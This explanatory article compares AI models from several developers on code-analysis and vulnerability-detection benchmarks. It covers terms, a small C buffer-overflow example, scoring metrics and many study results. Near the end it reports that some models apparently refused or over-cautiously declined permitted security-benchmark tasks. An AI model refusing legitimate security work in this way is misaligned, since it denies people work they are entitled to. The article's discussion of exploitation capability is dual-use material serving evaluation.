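# Comparing AI models from different developers on code analysis and security tasks

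## What is compared, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models can read source code, explain what it does and find mistakes in it that an attacker could use. Buyers, governments and security teams want to know which model does this work best. Comparisons mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Evaluators have tested models on targets ranging from a function of a few lines to a simulated company network, and the model that ranks first on one test may rank lower on another.

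### What a vulnerability is

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. Many are small omissions. This invented function, in the language C, reads a name out of a message that arrives over a network:

```c
void read_name(const unsigned char *packet) {
    char name[16];
    size_t length = packet[0];
    memcpy(name, packet + 1, length);
}
```

The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, and the function copies that many bytes into a space that holds 16. If a sender puts 200 in the first byte, the program writes 184 bytes past the end of that space, over whatever it keeps there. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who builds the message carefully may be able to make the program run instructions they chose. Adding the line `if (length > sizeof name) return;` before the copy prevents this. Security specialists sort such mistakes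 into categories of weakness called CWEs, and this one belongs to CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. Another category is path traversal, where a crafted file name leads a program to open files outside its intended folder.

Whoever finds a flaw like this normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers confirm it, write a patch (a correction to the code) and publish an advisory, which tells users which versions have the flaw and where to get the fix. The maintainers or another authorised body also give the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for a single known vulnerability. One recent flaw was in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google fixed it and assigned it CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI described the cause as a safety check omitted during an integer conversion, which could let an attacker reach memory out of bounds.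 This omission is similar to the missing line in `read_name`.

An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw the maintainers don't yet know about. It becomes a known vulnerability, or n-day, once someone has disclosed or patched it. Known vulnerabilities are convenient for testing because the right answer is on record, but that answer may have been in a model's training data. Unknown ones avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check the details of a claimed discovery until the fixes are out. For example, SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI said its GPT-5.6-Cyber model had identified more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a well-known operating system, and that the company was working with partners and maintainers to disclose and fix them.

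### Model, agent and harness

The simplest test is to paste a function into a prompt and ask the model whether the function has a vulnerability. The model answers once and cannot run anything. Harder tests use an agent, which is a model running in a harness that lets it act over many steps. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits.

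The harness and the model take turns. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for every use of `memcpy` in the project. The harness runs the command on an isolated machine and sends back the output, and the model replies with its next command. The exchange ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or money. Unlike a model that has only the pasted function and must guess, an agent examining `read_name` can look up the code that calls it and see whether that code already checks the length. It can also compile the program and send it a long message.

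A score therefore belongs to the model, the harness and the settings together. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, a survey of how researchers test models on code, write one evaluation as a list of seven parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle A, C, M, T, V, B, H \rangle$$

Here *A* is the software and the task, *C* the context available to the model, *M* the model with any adaptation, *T* the tools and permissions, *V* the validators (the checks that decide whether an answer counts), *B* the budget for computation and retries, and *H* any human help. In their view, two scores are directly comparable only if the evaluator has controlled the differences in these parts or analysed them openly. Most leaderboards emphasise *M*, but the other six parts can also affect the score.

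Even *M* must be specified carefully, because results can depend on the model's effort setting and exact version. The effort setting governs how much a current model reasons before answering. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had one OpenAI model draw a pelican on a bicycle at three effort levels. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max", a nearly eightfold range. The same setting applies to code analysis, so a write-up that omits it can leave out a large difference in spending. A model name can also refer to different versions over time. The developer page for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a security model for approved users, lists a fixed version called `gpt-5.6-cyber` and an alias ending in "latest", which may point to a different model a few months later.

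Developers themselves treat the harness as separate from the model. OpenAI's product page for *Daybreak*, its cyber defence programme, lists "frontier models" and "the Codex harness" as two components. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access".

### The models in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its leading general model, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. According to OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused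 AI model amid growing alarm*).

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also has the Opus line, now at Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, Anthropic directs most coding work to Opus and presents Fable for ambitious, open-ended technical tasks. Someone testing "Claude" on routine code review has to decide which of these models a real customer would use.

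"Gemini 4" is also a family of models. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to everyone on 13 October. Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen followed in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a less expensive model for complex coding and analysis. Google's specialist security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, belongs to a cheaper line and came out earlier, on 2 September. Only vetted security teams can use it (Markovic, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*).

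xAI's current entry is Grok 4.7. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Open weights have one plain advantage for a tester, which is that the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy already on the tester's own disk.

### From snippets to networks

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers first tested its security skills mostly by showing it short code snippets and asking whether they were flawed. Evaluators have since moved to whole projects and to agents. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* contrasted models that complete a few lines in an editor with models that work alone "for hours or even days".

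An evaluator can now ask a model seven different questions, which range roughly from easy to hard. `read_name` can serve as an example for nearly all of them.

1. Can the model reason about this code? The evaluator asks what the function does with a message whose first byte is 40. Careful tracing is enough.
2. Is this code flawed? The model says yes or no about a function in its prompt, and sometimes names the CWE.
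3. Where in this repository is the flaw? A repository is the full collection of a project's files. The function now sits among thousands of others and nobody points to it.
4. Can the model show that the flaw is real? It has to produce a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the vulnerability. Here that would be a message that crashes the program.
5. Can it fix the flaw? The patch must stop the overflow and still let ordinary names through.
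6. Can it exploit the flaw? An exploit uses a vulnerability to gain control or access, which is more than causing a crash. Many tests of this skill are capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles that a player solves by obtaining a secret string, the flag.
7. Can it take a whole network? On a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack or defence exercises, the agent has to get into one machine and work its way to others.

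The order is only approximate. Adding the missing line to `read_name` is far easier than exploiting the flaw, and easier than finding it in a large project, but a design flaw in a login system may be easy to exploit and very hard to repair. Success at one task also does not establish success at another. Lin and colleagues point out that a high score for sorting functions into safe and unsafe does not show that anyone could exploit the flaws. Tests on single functions also cannot support claims about whole repositories.

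The scoring method also depends on what the model produces. An evaluator can run a proof of concept, a patch or an exploit and see what happens, but if the model only gives an opinion about code, the evaluator needs ground truth, which is the set of answers against which a benchmark scores a model.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a project contains 10 real flaws. A model reports 8, and 6 of those reports are right. Its precision, the share of reports that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reported, is 6/10, or 60%. Low precision wastes the time of whoever must read the reports, and low recall leaves holes open. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

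$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which is meant to stop a model from scoring well on one alone, but this doesn't always work. If 50 of 100 functions have a flaw, a program that calls every function flawed without reading any has 50% precision, 100% recall and, again, an F1 of 0.67. If only 1 function in 100 has a flaw, which is more like real software, the same program gets an F1 of about 0.02. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the tested functions had flaws. Lin and colleagues single out PrimeVul, a collection of labelled functions, for using a realistic balance.

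Mistakes in the ground truth also distort all three measures. If the project above has an eleventh, unlisted flaw, a model that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm. Some datasets take their labels from automatic analysers, and Lin and colleagues cite a comparison with human judgements that showed substantial disagreement from one sample to the next. They add that recall and false-alarm rates do not measure the work of sorting reports, the time to a fix, or whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

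### Who makes the comparisons

Developers can test their own models in ways outsiders often can't. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing exploits with its production safeguards switched off, and compared it with its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows whether OpenAI has improved, but it is little help to a buyer choosing between OpenAI and Google. *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber included a success rate on an internal benchmark, which outsiders cannot rerun.

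These companies have a commercial interest in such figures because they use them to sell security products. That interest doesn't always favour a high score, since a strong result in attack also has drawbacks for the developer. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, and says it significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

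Developers also publish lists of impressive finds. Lin and colleagues grade evidence on four levels: curated examples, controlled benchmarks, tests in working repositories, and long use in real operations. A list of finds alone counts as curated examples. It shows that a model can make such finds, but without a count of attempts or false alarms, it gives no rate to compare with other models.

Public institutes and independent evaluators have a different purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, want to know how much harm a model could cause. They focus more on the upper limit of its abilities than on its price or its false alarms in everyday review. They often depend on developers for early or unrestricted access. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the report on testing that accompanies the model,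 has sections on work by both organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the whole card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Academics have built many of the benchmarks that everyone else uses, and they tend to publish their data and methods. Journals and conferences reward a new benchmark or a surprising failure more than a re-run of an old test on new models. Research also takes longer to publish than developers take to release new models. The survey by Lin and colleagues covers work up to 31 May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 or Google released Gemini 4. A paper that old may still have sound methods even when its ranking no longer helps a buyer.

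Security vendors sell scanners and services, many of them now built on the models being compared. Unlike most academics, they have real customers' code and staff whose job is to sort true reports from false ones. They also have an incentive to find that a model does poorly on its own but well inside their harness. Some have ties to the companies whose models they rank. For example, OpenAI counts "ecosystem partners" among the components of Daybreak. A vendor's partnerships are therefore worth checking before relying on its table.

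## Testing a model on code it is handed

In many tests, the evaluator gives the model a function, a short program or a proposed change, and the model only has to judge it. These tests are cheap and quick to score, but the scores are easy to misread because the evaluator has already done the searching and has often chosen a much higher proportion of flawed code than a real project contains.

### Predicting what a program does

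The most basic task is to predict what a program will do when it runs. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short Python programs with their inputs and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. To make the task harder, they used about four programs for each of 60 problems, which did the same job in different ways, and a model had to be right about all of them. They also asked about values partway through a run, such as what a variable holds on the second pass through a loop.

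With a plain prompt, GPT-5 got every output right on 85% of the problems but answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. Claude 4.5 scored 66% and 62%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 42% and 28%. When the prompt told GPT-5 to reason step by step, its 19% rose to 65%, so much of the gap between its two scores came from the prompt. Intermediate values matter in security work. Whether `read_name`, the example function from the previous section, overflows depends on the value of `length` at the moment of the copy, which a model can get wrong even when it predicts the program's final output correctly.

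Models also tended to do best on programs written by a model of the same family. OpenAI's models scored 98% on code from OpenAI models, clearly more than on code from other developers' models. A comparison that uses code generated by one developer's model may therefore favour that developer's models.

### Tracing where values come from

To find a flaw, a reader usually has to work out where a value comes from and which conditions guard its use. In `read_name`, the number of bytes copied depends on `length`, and `length` depends on the first byte of the message, which the sender controls. This chain is a data dependence. The one-line fix adds a control dependence, because the copy now runs only if the length check passes.

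Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, an unrelated benchmark despite the name, tested ten models on both. They added information flow, which covers any way one value can influence another, including by deciding which branch of the program runs. From 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines in C/C++, Java and Python, they made 12,553 questions. Some questions ask whether one variable or line depends on another, and if so through which chain. Others ask for a list of everything that a given variable or line depends on. A chain counts only if every link is right, and a list only if it is complete and has nothing extra. On a smaller set of 1,584 questions, three of the models scored as follows:

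| Model | Does a dependence exist? (F1) | Correct chains | Correct lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

All three models are long out of date, but the table is still useful for designing tests. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than a point apart on the yes-or-no question but 11 points apart on chains, so asking only for a verdict can hide a real difference in how well two models follow the code. Models were also more likely to claim that a dependence existed when the prompt asked for a chain as well as a verdict, which raised recall and lowered precision.

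Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models understand the connections between functions, rather than single functions. For *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,129 small programs drawn from public repositories and recorded which functions called which. Models had to predict those calls from the source code. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average F1 of 72.9%, GPT-5.4 reached 60.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.8%. Gemini scored lowest of the three because it listed only 23% of the calls, though its precision was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

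The scoring penalizes some answers that a security reviewer would find useful. The ground truth contains only the calls made in one run, so a model loses precision if it lists a call in a branch that the run didn't take, even if another input would trigger it. Vulnerabilities are often in such branches. Li and colleagues found that listing such calls was one of three main types of error in Opus 4.6's answers.

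Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICALL-BENCH*, used newer models and much larger programs, averaging about 75,000 lines. The models got the compiled files without the source code and had to work out the possible destinations of indirect calls, where the program picks which function to call while it runs. A model passed a file only if its answer contained no error that Yao and colleagues could verify. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of 100 files and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 72%, each with inspection tools and in its own developer's harness. Each system had one run per file. On the 50 files short enough to fit in a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 88% with tools and 32% when it could only read the text. No model reached 50% on these files by reading alone.

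Models from 2025 could answer most simple questions about a short function. In October 2026, much stronger models still failed on whole programs when they had no tools.

### Reviewing a proposed change

In code review, a developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a reviewer comments on anything wrong with it. To test AI reviewers, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had eventually fixed. They used the version history to find the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, then gave it to the AI reviewers. The full set has 584 cases with one known defect each, and they ran the reviewers on 174 of them. A reviewer scores if any of its comments identifies the defect.

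The best systems found about a third of the defects. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, both in a harness that had the model criticise and revise its own review. But the share of comments worth reading was 17 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2. Both found nearly half of the severe defects.

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. Google doesn't disclose which model the product uses, so this result can't be read as a score for any named Gemini model. Pereira and colleagues tested no Claude model as a reviewer.

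A comment can't be checked by running it, so three models acted as judges. They mostly agreed on which system was better but not on how high the scores should be. Human experts weren't much more consistent, with pairwise agreement ranging from 0.48 to 0.75 on a sample of 60 comments. The test also provides little evidence about security in particular, because 83% of the defects were errors in program logic.

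*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) covers reviews that run over several rounds, with the code changing between rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had higher F1 scores than Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 in most programming languages. The two Chinese models made cautious predictions and missed many defects.

In a stricter form of review, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a short program meets a written requirement. The main worry here has been false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen reported that GPT-4o rejected 45% to 74% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark, when it had to explain its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 34% to 56%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 23% to 35%.

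Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and then checked the benchmarks' correctness labels. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the newer models rejected an average of 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 60.7% in the original results. Many of these programs turned out to be incorrect. In one of the three benchmarks, the released checking code defined its tests but never ran them, so a faulty program could not fail. After an audit against stronger tests, Farrag found counterexamples that exposed defects in 79 more programs.

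With corrected labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs under the full prompt and 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. Most of the apparent false alarms in the 20.3% figure came from errors in the answer key. The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt. If 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy, models given the full prompt would flag nearly all 10 along with about 5 correct ones, so roughly two in three reports would be right.

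False alarms are still a problem. Farrag cites Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed matched correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If nearly every model catches the planted bug, a comparison has to separate them by how often they reject correct code.

### A function goes in, a verdict comes out

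Labelled-function tests apply the same yes-or-no format to vulnerabilities. An evaluator usually builds and runs one like this:

1. Collect patches that fixed known vulnerabilities, usually ones with a CVE.
2. Take each function that a patch changed. Label the version before the patch "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe". Functions that the patch left alone can serve as further safe examples.
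3. Paste one function at a time into a prompt and ask for a verdict, sometimes with the CWE.
4. Compare the verdicts with the labels and count hits, misses and false alarms.

The two versions of `read_name` differ by one line, the length check. The version without it would be labeled "vulnerable" and the version with it "safe".

The labels in step 2 are often wrong. A developer who fixes an overflow may rename a variable in four other functions in the same patch, and a script that labels the old version of every changed function vulnerable will then mislabel those four. The opposite error is harder to detect, because a function labelled safe may contain a flaw that nobody has found yet.

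Ding and colleagues tried to fix this with PrimeVul, a dataset they described in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). It labels a function vulnerable only if the patch changed that function alone or the CVE's description points to it. They also removed duplicates and put newer code in the test set than in the training set, so that a model could not score well by memorizing the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul, an older dataset, but 3% on PrimeVul.

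PrimeVul also includes pairs made of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. A model passes a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the fixed one. Guessing by coin toss passes a quarter of the pairs on average, and flagging everything passes none. GPT-4 did about as well as guessing on this stricter test. That result is more than two years old and doesn't show how current models perform, but the paired design is still a good way to tell whether a model has understood the flaw or has only noticed that the code looks risky.

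Even with better labels, a test can leave out context the model needs. If the code that calls `read_name` already checks the length, the function is harmless in that program, but a model that sees only the function can't know this. "Vulnerable" and "it depends on the caller" are both sensible responses, but the test accepts only one answer. Some responses counted as errors are therefore reasonable given the code the model was shown.

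### Six general models on 150 functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) compares models from three of the big developers. It tested six general models on the same 150 functions in C, Java and Python, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 safe. A model scored a hit only if it labelled the function vulnerable and identified the exact CWE. All the authors work for SuperIntel, which promotes its own specialised security models, and they also tested one of these.

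| Model | Recall | Precision | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 (OpenAI) | 82% | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), reasoning off | 74% | 71% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 73% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 78% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 68% | 46% |
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 90% | 10% |

The Claude and Gemini models found more of the vulnerable functions than Codex 5.3 but raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found 71 of the 78 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 26 safe ones, while Codex found 64 and wrongly flagged 11. Opus might suit someone who must not miss a flaw, though a team with few people to check reports would probably prefer Codex. The paper ranks the models by an F1 averaged over vulnerable and safe functions, which puts Codex at 0.833 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.811. On the ordinary F1 for vulnerable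 functions, they are nearly level at 0.84 and 0.83.

C was the hardest language for precision. Four of the six general models had a recall of 0.95 or more on C, but a precision of 0.58 or less. Dahiya and colleagues point to common C practices, such as pointer arithmetic and manual memory management, which look dangerous even when they are safe. SuperIntel's model did much better on the other two languages, with no errors on Java and a precision of 0.96 on Python.

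SuperIntel ran the test that its own model won, so the result needs some scrutiny. The counts look consistent, and every model got the same prompts. But SuperIntel trained its model to answer "safe" when in doubt, which helps precision but lowers recall, and the model came fifth of seven on recall. The general models had no such training, and the test doesn't show how they would do if prompted to be equally cautious. GPT-5.4's low recall partly reflects a setting, because it ran without reasoning and answered in about a second, while Opus 4.7 took almost a minute on average. The exact-CWE rule also counts a model as wrong when it spots the flaw but picks a neighbouring category, such as incorrect authorisation instead of missing authorisation.

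With so few functions, small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. The recall figures for both Claude models and both Gemini models differ by at most two functions.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

The security vendor AISLE ran a much narrower test of false alarms on many more models. Fort's April 2026 post, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes a short Java program from a public set of security exercises. The program appears to contain a textbook SQL injection, a flaw in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. It makes a list of three items with the user's text in the middle, removes the first item, and then uses the item at position 1. Positions in Java start at 0, so the program picks the last of the original three items, a harmless constant, and the user's text never reaches the database.

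Fort lists results for 33 models, and size and price were a poor guide to who got it right:

- OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three of their runs, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 in all four.
- Claude Opus 4.6 was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong and said confidently that the program used the user's text.
- GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were wrong.
- OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b was right, and its larger sibling GPT-OSS-120b was wrong.

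Fort concludes that small open models often beat expensive ones on this task, but the evidence is thin. Fort tested only one program, ran many models only once, and added newer models after first running the test in May 2025. Fort also thinks the exercise was almost certainly in the models' training data. The grading required judgement too. Fort writes in the post's summary that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but the appendix lists partial or borderline passes for three of them, including Opus 4.5, which traced the list correctly and then described the result in a confusing way. The conclusion also suits AISLE's business, because AISLE sells a security system that can run on different developers' models, and Fort argues in the post that the system matters more than the model.

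A follow-up in the same post is more informative because it tests models on both the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. A reader had noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in a FreeBSD function after the maintainers had fixed it. Like the bug in `read_name`, the original bug copied data into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length. Fort gave both versions to six models, three times each. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the patched version in 12 of 18, often on the grounds that a negative length could pass the new check, which is impossible because the length is unsigned. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which had failed the Java exercise, was right about both versions in every run.

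Testing only the vulnerable version would have given all six models a perfect score. The prompt probably contributed, as Fort acknowledges. Asking a model to look for vulnerabilities in one isolated function suggests that the function contains one.

### From a balanced test to a real project

The C results from Dahiya and colleagues show how much the share of flawed code matters. If a test has 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, a model with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.58 flags 95 of the vulnerable ones. For those 95 to make up 58% of its reports, it must also flag about 69 of the safe functions, so a model can have a precision above one half and still flag most of the safe code.

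If the same model were given 1,000 functions from a real project, 10 of them vulnerable, it would flag 9.5 of the vulnerable ones on average, along with 69% of the other 990, or about 680. Only 9.5 of its roughly 690 reports would be right, a precision of 1.4%. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take about 115 hours and find nine or ten flaws. Reading all 1,000 functions without the model would not take much longer.

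In general, if *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the share of safe functions that the model flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. In the example above, half the reports would be right only if the model flagged no more than about 1% of safe functions. All seven models in the table flag far more than that. At their rates across all three languages, Codex 5.3 would have a precision of about 5% in such a project, and SuperIntel's own model about 8%.

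Two models' precision figures are comparable only if their tests had the same share of vulnerable code, but the ratio of *r* to *f* can be compared even when the shares differ. That ratio is about 5.4 for Codex 5.3, 3.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 for Opus 4.7. For a given *p*, the model with the higher ratio has the higher precision.

The 1.4% is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. It assumes that the model would flag ordinary code as often as it flags the safe functions in the test. If those are mostly patched versions of vulnerable functions, they are unusually hard to recognize as safe, whereas a typical project is full of functions that only format a date or return a setting. Real products also check a model's reports before a person sees them. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks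 saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products when it used Claude Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The rate dropped once the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. If the 30% is the share of reports that were wrong, precision was around 70%. Vendors often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of reports that were wrong, while researchers usually mean *f*, and the two can differ enormously for the same model.

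### When to choose this kind of test

A labelled-function test suits a buyer who will use the model in the same way. Many companies already have a scanner that picks out suspicious functions and need a model to sort real flaws from false alarms. Among these preselected functions, the share with flaws may be 10% or 30% instead of 1%. The test is also a quick way to rule out weak candidates, since Opus 4.7, one of the slowest models in the Dahiya comparison, analyzed all 150 functions in 49 minutes. It can also show whether a new prompt or a model update has made false alarms more common.

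A buyer can avoid most of the problems above by building a small private test set from recent patches to their own software. The set should pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and each prompt should include the code that calls the function. Someone who knows the software should check the labels, and check them again wherever several models disagree with the answer key. The buyer should report *r* and *f* separately, then calculate precision for the share of flaws expected in practice. For xAI's models, a private test may be the only option, as neither Dahiya and colleagues nor Fort tested Grok. Both evaluations also predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

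Lin and colleagues argue that a controlled benchmark supports claims about which system did better under the stated conditions. Correctly assessing a pasted function doesn't show that the model would have opened the file it came from. Fort treats results on preselected code as an upper limit on what the same models would find in a full scan, where nobody tells them which of several thousand functions to read.

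## Testing the search for flaws in a whole repository

To find the flaw in `read_name` in a whole repository, a model first has to open the right file. It usually can't read everything, so it searches for revealing words such as `memcpy`, guesses from file names where outside data enters, follows calls between files and eventually stops looking. A model that judges code well can still miss a flaw because it never opened the file. Most repository tests count this as a miss, just as they do when a model opens the file but overlooks the flaw.

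### The same bug in a full file and on its own

Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models on two bugs that Anthropic had discussed when it presented Claude Mythos, one in OpenBSD's handling of network acknowledgements and the other in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The researchers gave each model the whole source file and asked it to find the vulnerability, then gave it only the function with the bug. Each model had eight attempts at each version. The table counts the attempts in which the model's main finding was the right bug, even if its explanation was incomplete.

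| Model | OpenBSD, full file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, full file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could recognise both bugs but almost never picked them out of a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD bug even when given only the code containing it, so a better search would not have helped it find that bug.

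Some attempts scored zero even though the model mentioned the right function. In seven of its eight attempts at the full FreeBSD file, Opus named a different bug before getting to the right function. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight full-file attempts but made it the main finding only once.

Two bugs are a small sample, and the models had a plain prompt. Semgrep also sells conventional tools, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that such tools should pick out suspicious code before a model reads it. But performance drops a lot when the models get a whole file instead of a single function, and a repository is far larger than a file.

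### The Vulnerability Localization Benchmark

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models search a repository for flaws. The team at Cisco's Foundation AI group took 500 published security advisories from 290 repositories. Each advisory links a vulnerability to the change that fixed it, so the team could save every project as it stood just before and just after the fix.

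An agent gets the earlier version and the standard description of one weakness class, such as path traversal. It gets no advisory text, CVE number or file name. It can list, search and read files through a terminal, but it can't change or run anything. Within 15 commands, it has to submit the files it identifies as containing the flaw or declare that there is none. An agent then gets the patched version with the same instructions, and the right response is to report no file.

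The answer key for the first part is the set of source files that the patch changed, excluding tests and documentation. If the patch changed three files and the agent submits two, one of which is right, the agent's precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3, and its file F1 is 0.40. Priyanshu and colleagues averaged file F1 over all 500 tasks and three runs.

The best of 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting, scored 0.229. It named exactly the right files in 10% of attempts and at least one right file in 36%. It named only wrong files in another 48%, and it ran out of commands in nearly all the rest. No model named a single right file on 38.4% of the tasks.

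| System | File F1 | Patched repositories in which it still reported a file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 0.229 | 72% |
| Antares-3B, trained for this task | 0.223 | 97% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 81% |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 0.186 | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.102 | 61% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.098 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.095 | 37% |
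| Semgrep scanner | 0.086 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 13% |
| CodeQL scanner | 0.023 | 1% |

Semgrep's scanner and CodeQL are static-analysis tools, which apply fixed rules and use no language model. Semgrep's scanner outperformed GPT-5. Its recall of 0.155 was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.153, but its precision was half as high. A third tool, Horusec, scored 0.020. Semgrep's score fell to 0.052 when the team gave it only the rules for the weakness class in question.

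The right-hand column is hard to interpret alone, because a model that never reports anything would score a perfect 0%. One of the small Granite models did this, and its file F1 was zero. It therefore helps to compare how often the same model submitted files before and after the fix. GPT-5.5 submitted at least one file for about 84% of the vulnerable repositories, and for 72% or 81% of the patched ones, depending on effort. Gemini 3 Pro went from about 73% to 67%. The patch made little difference to how often either model submitted files. GLM-5.2's rate fell much more, from about 71% to 42%, although its file F1 was lower than GPT-5.5's.

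GLM-5.2 may sometimes have reported no flaw by accident. On a patched repository, an agent that runs out of commands without submitting a file, or refuses the task, gets the same credit as one that correctly declares the repository clean. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that caution about security work also explains why GPT-5 scored below the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

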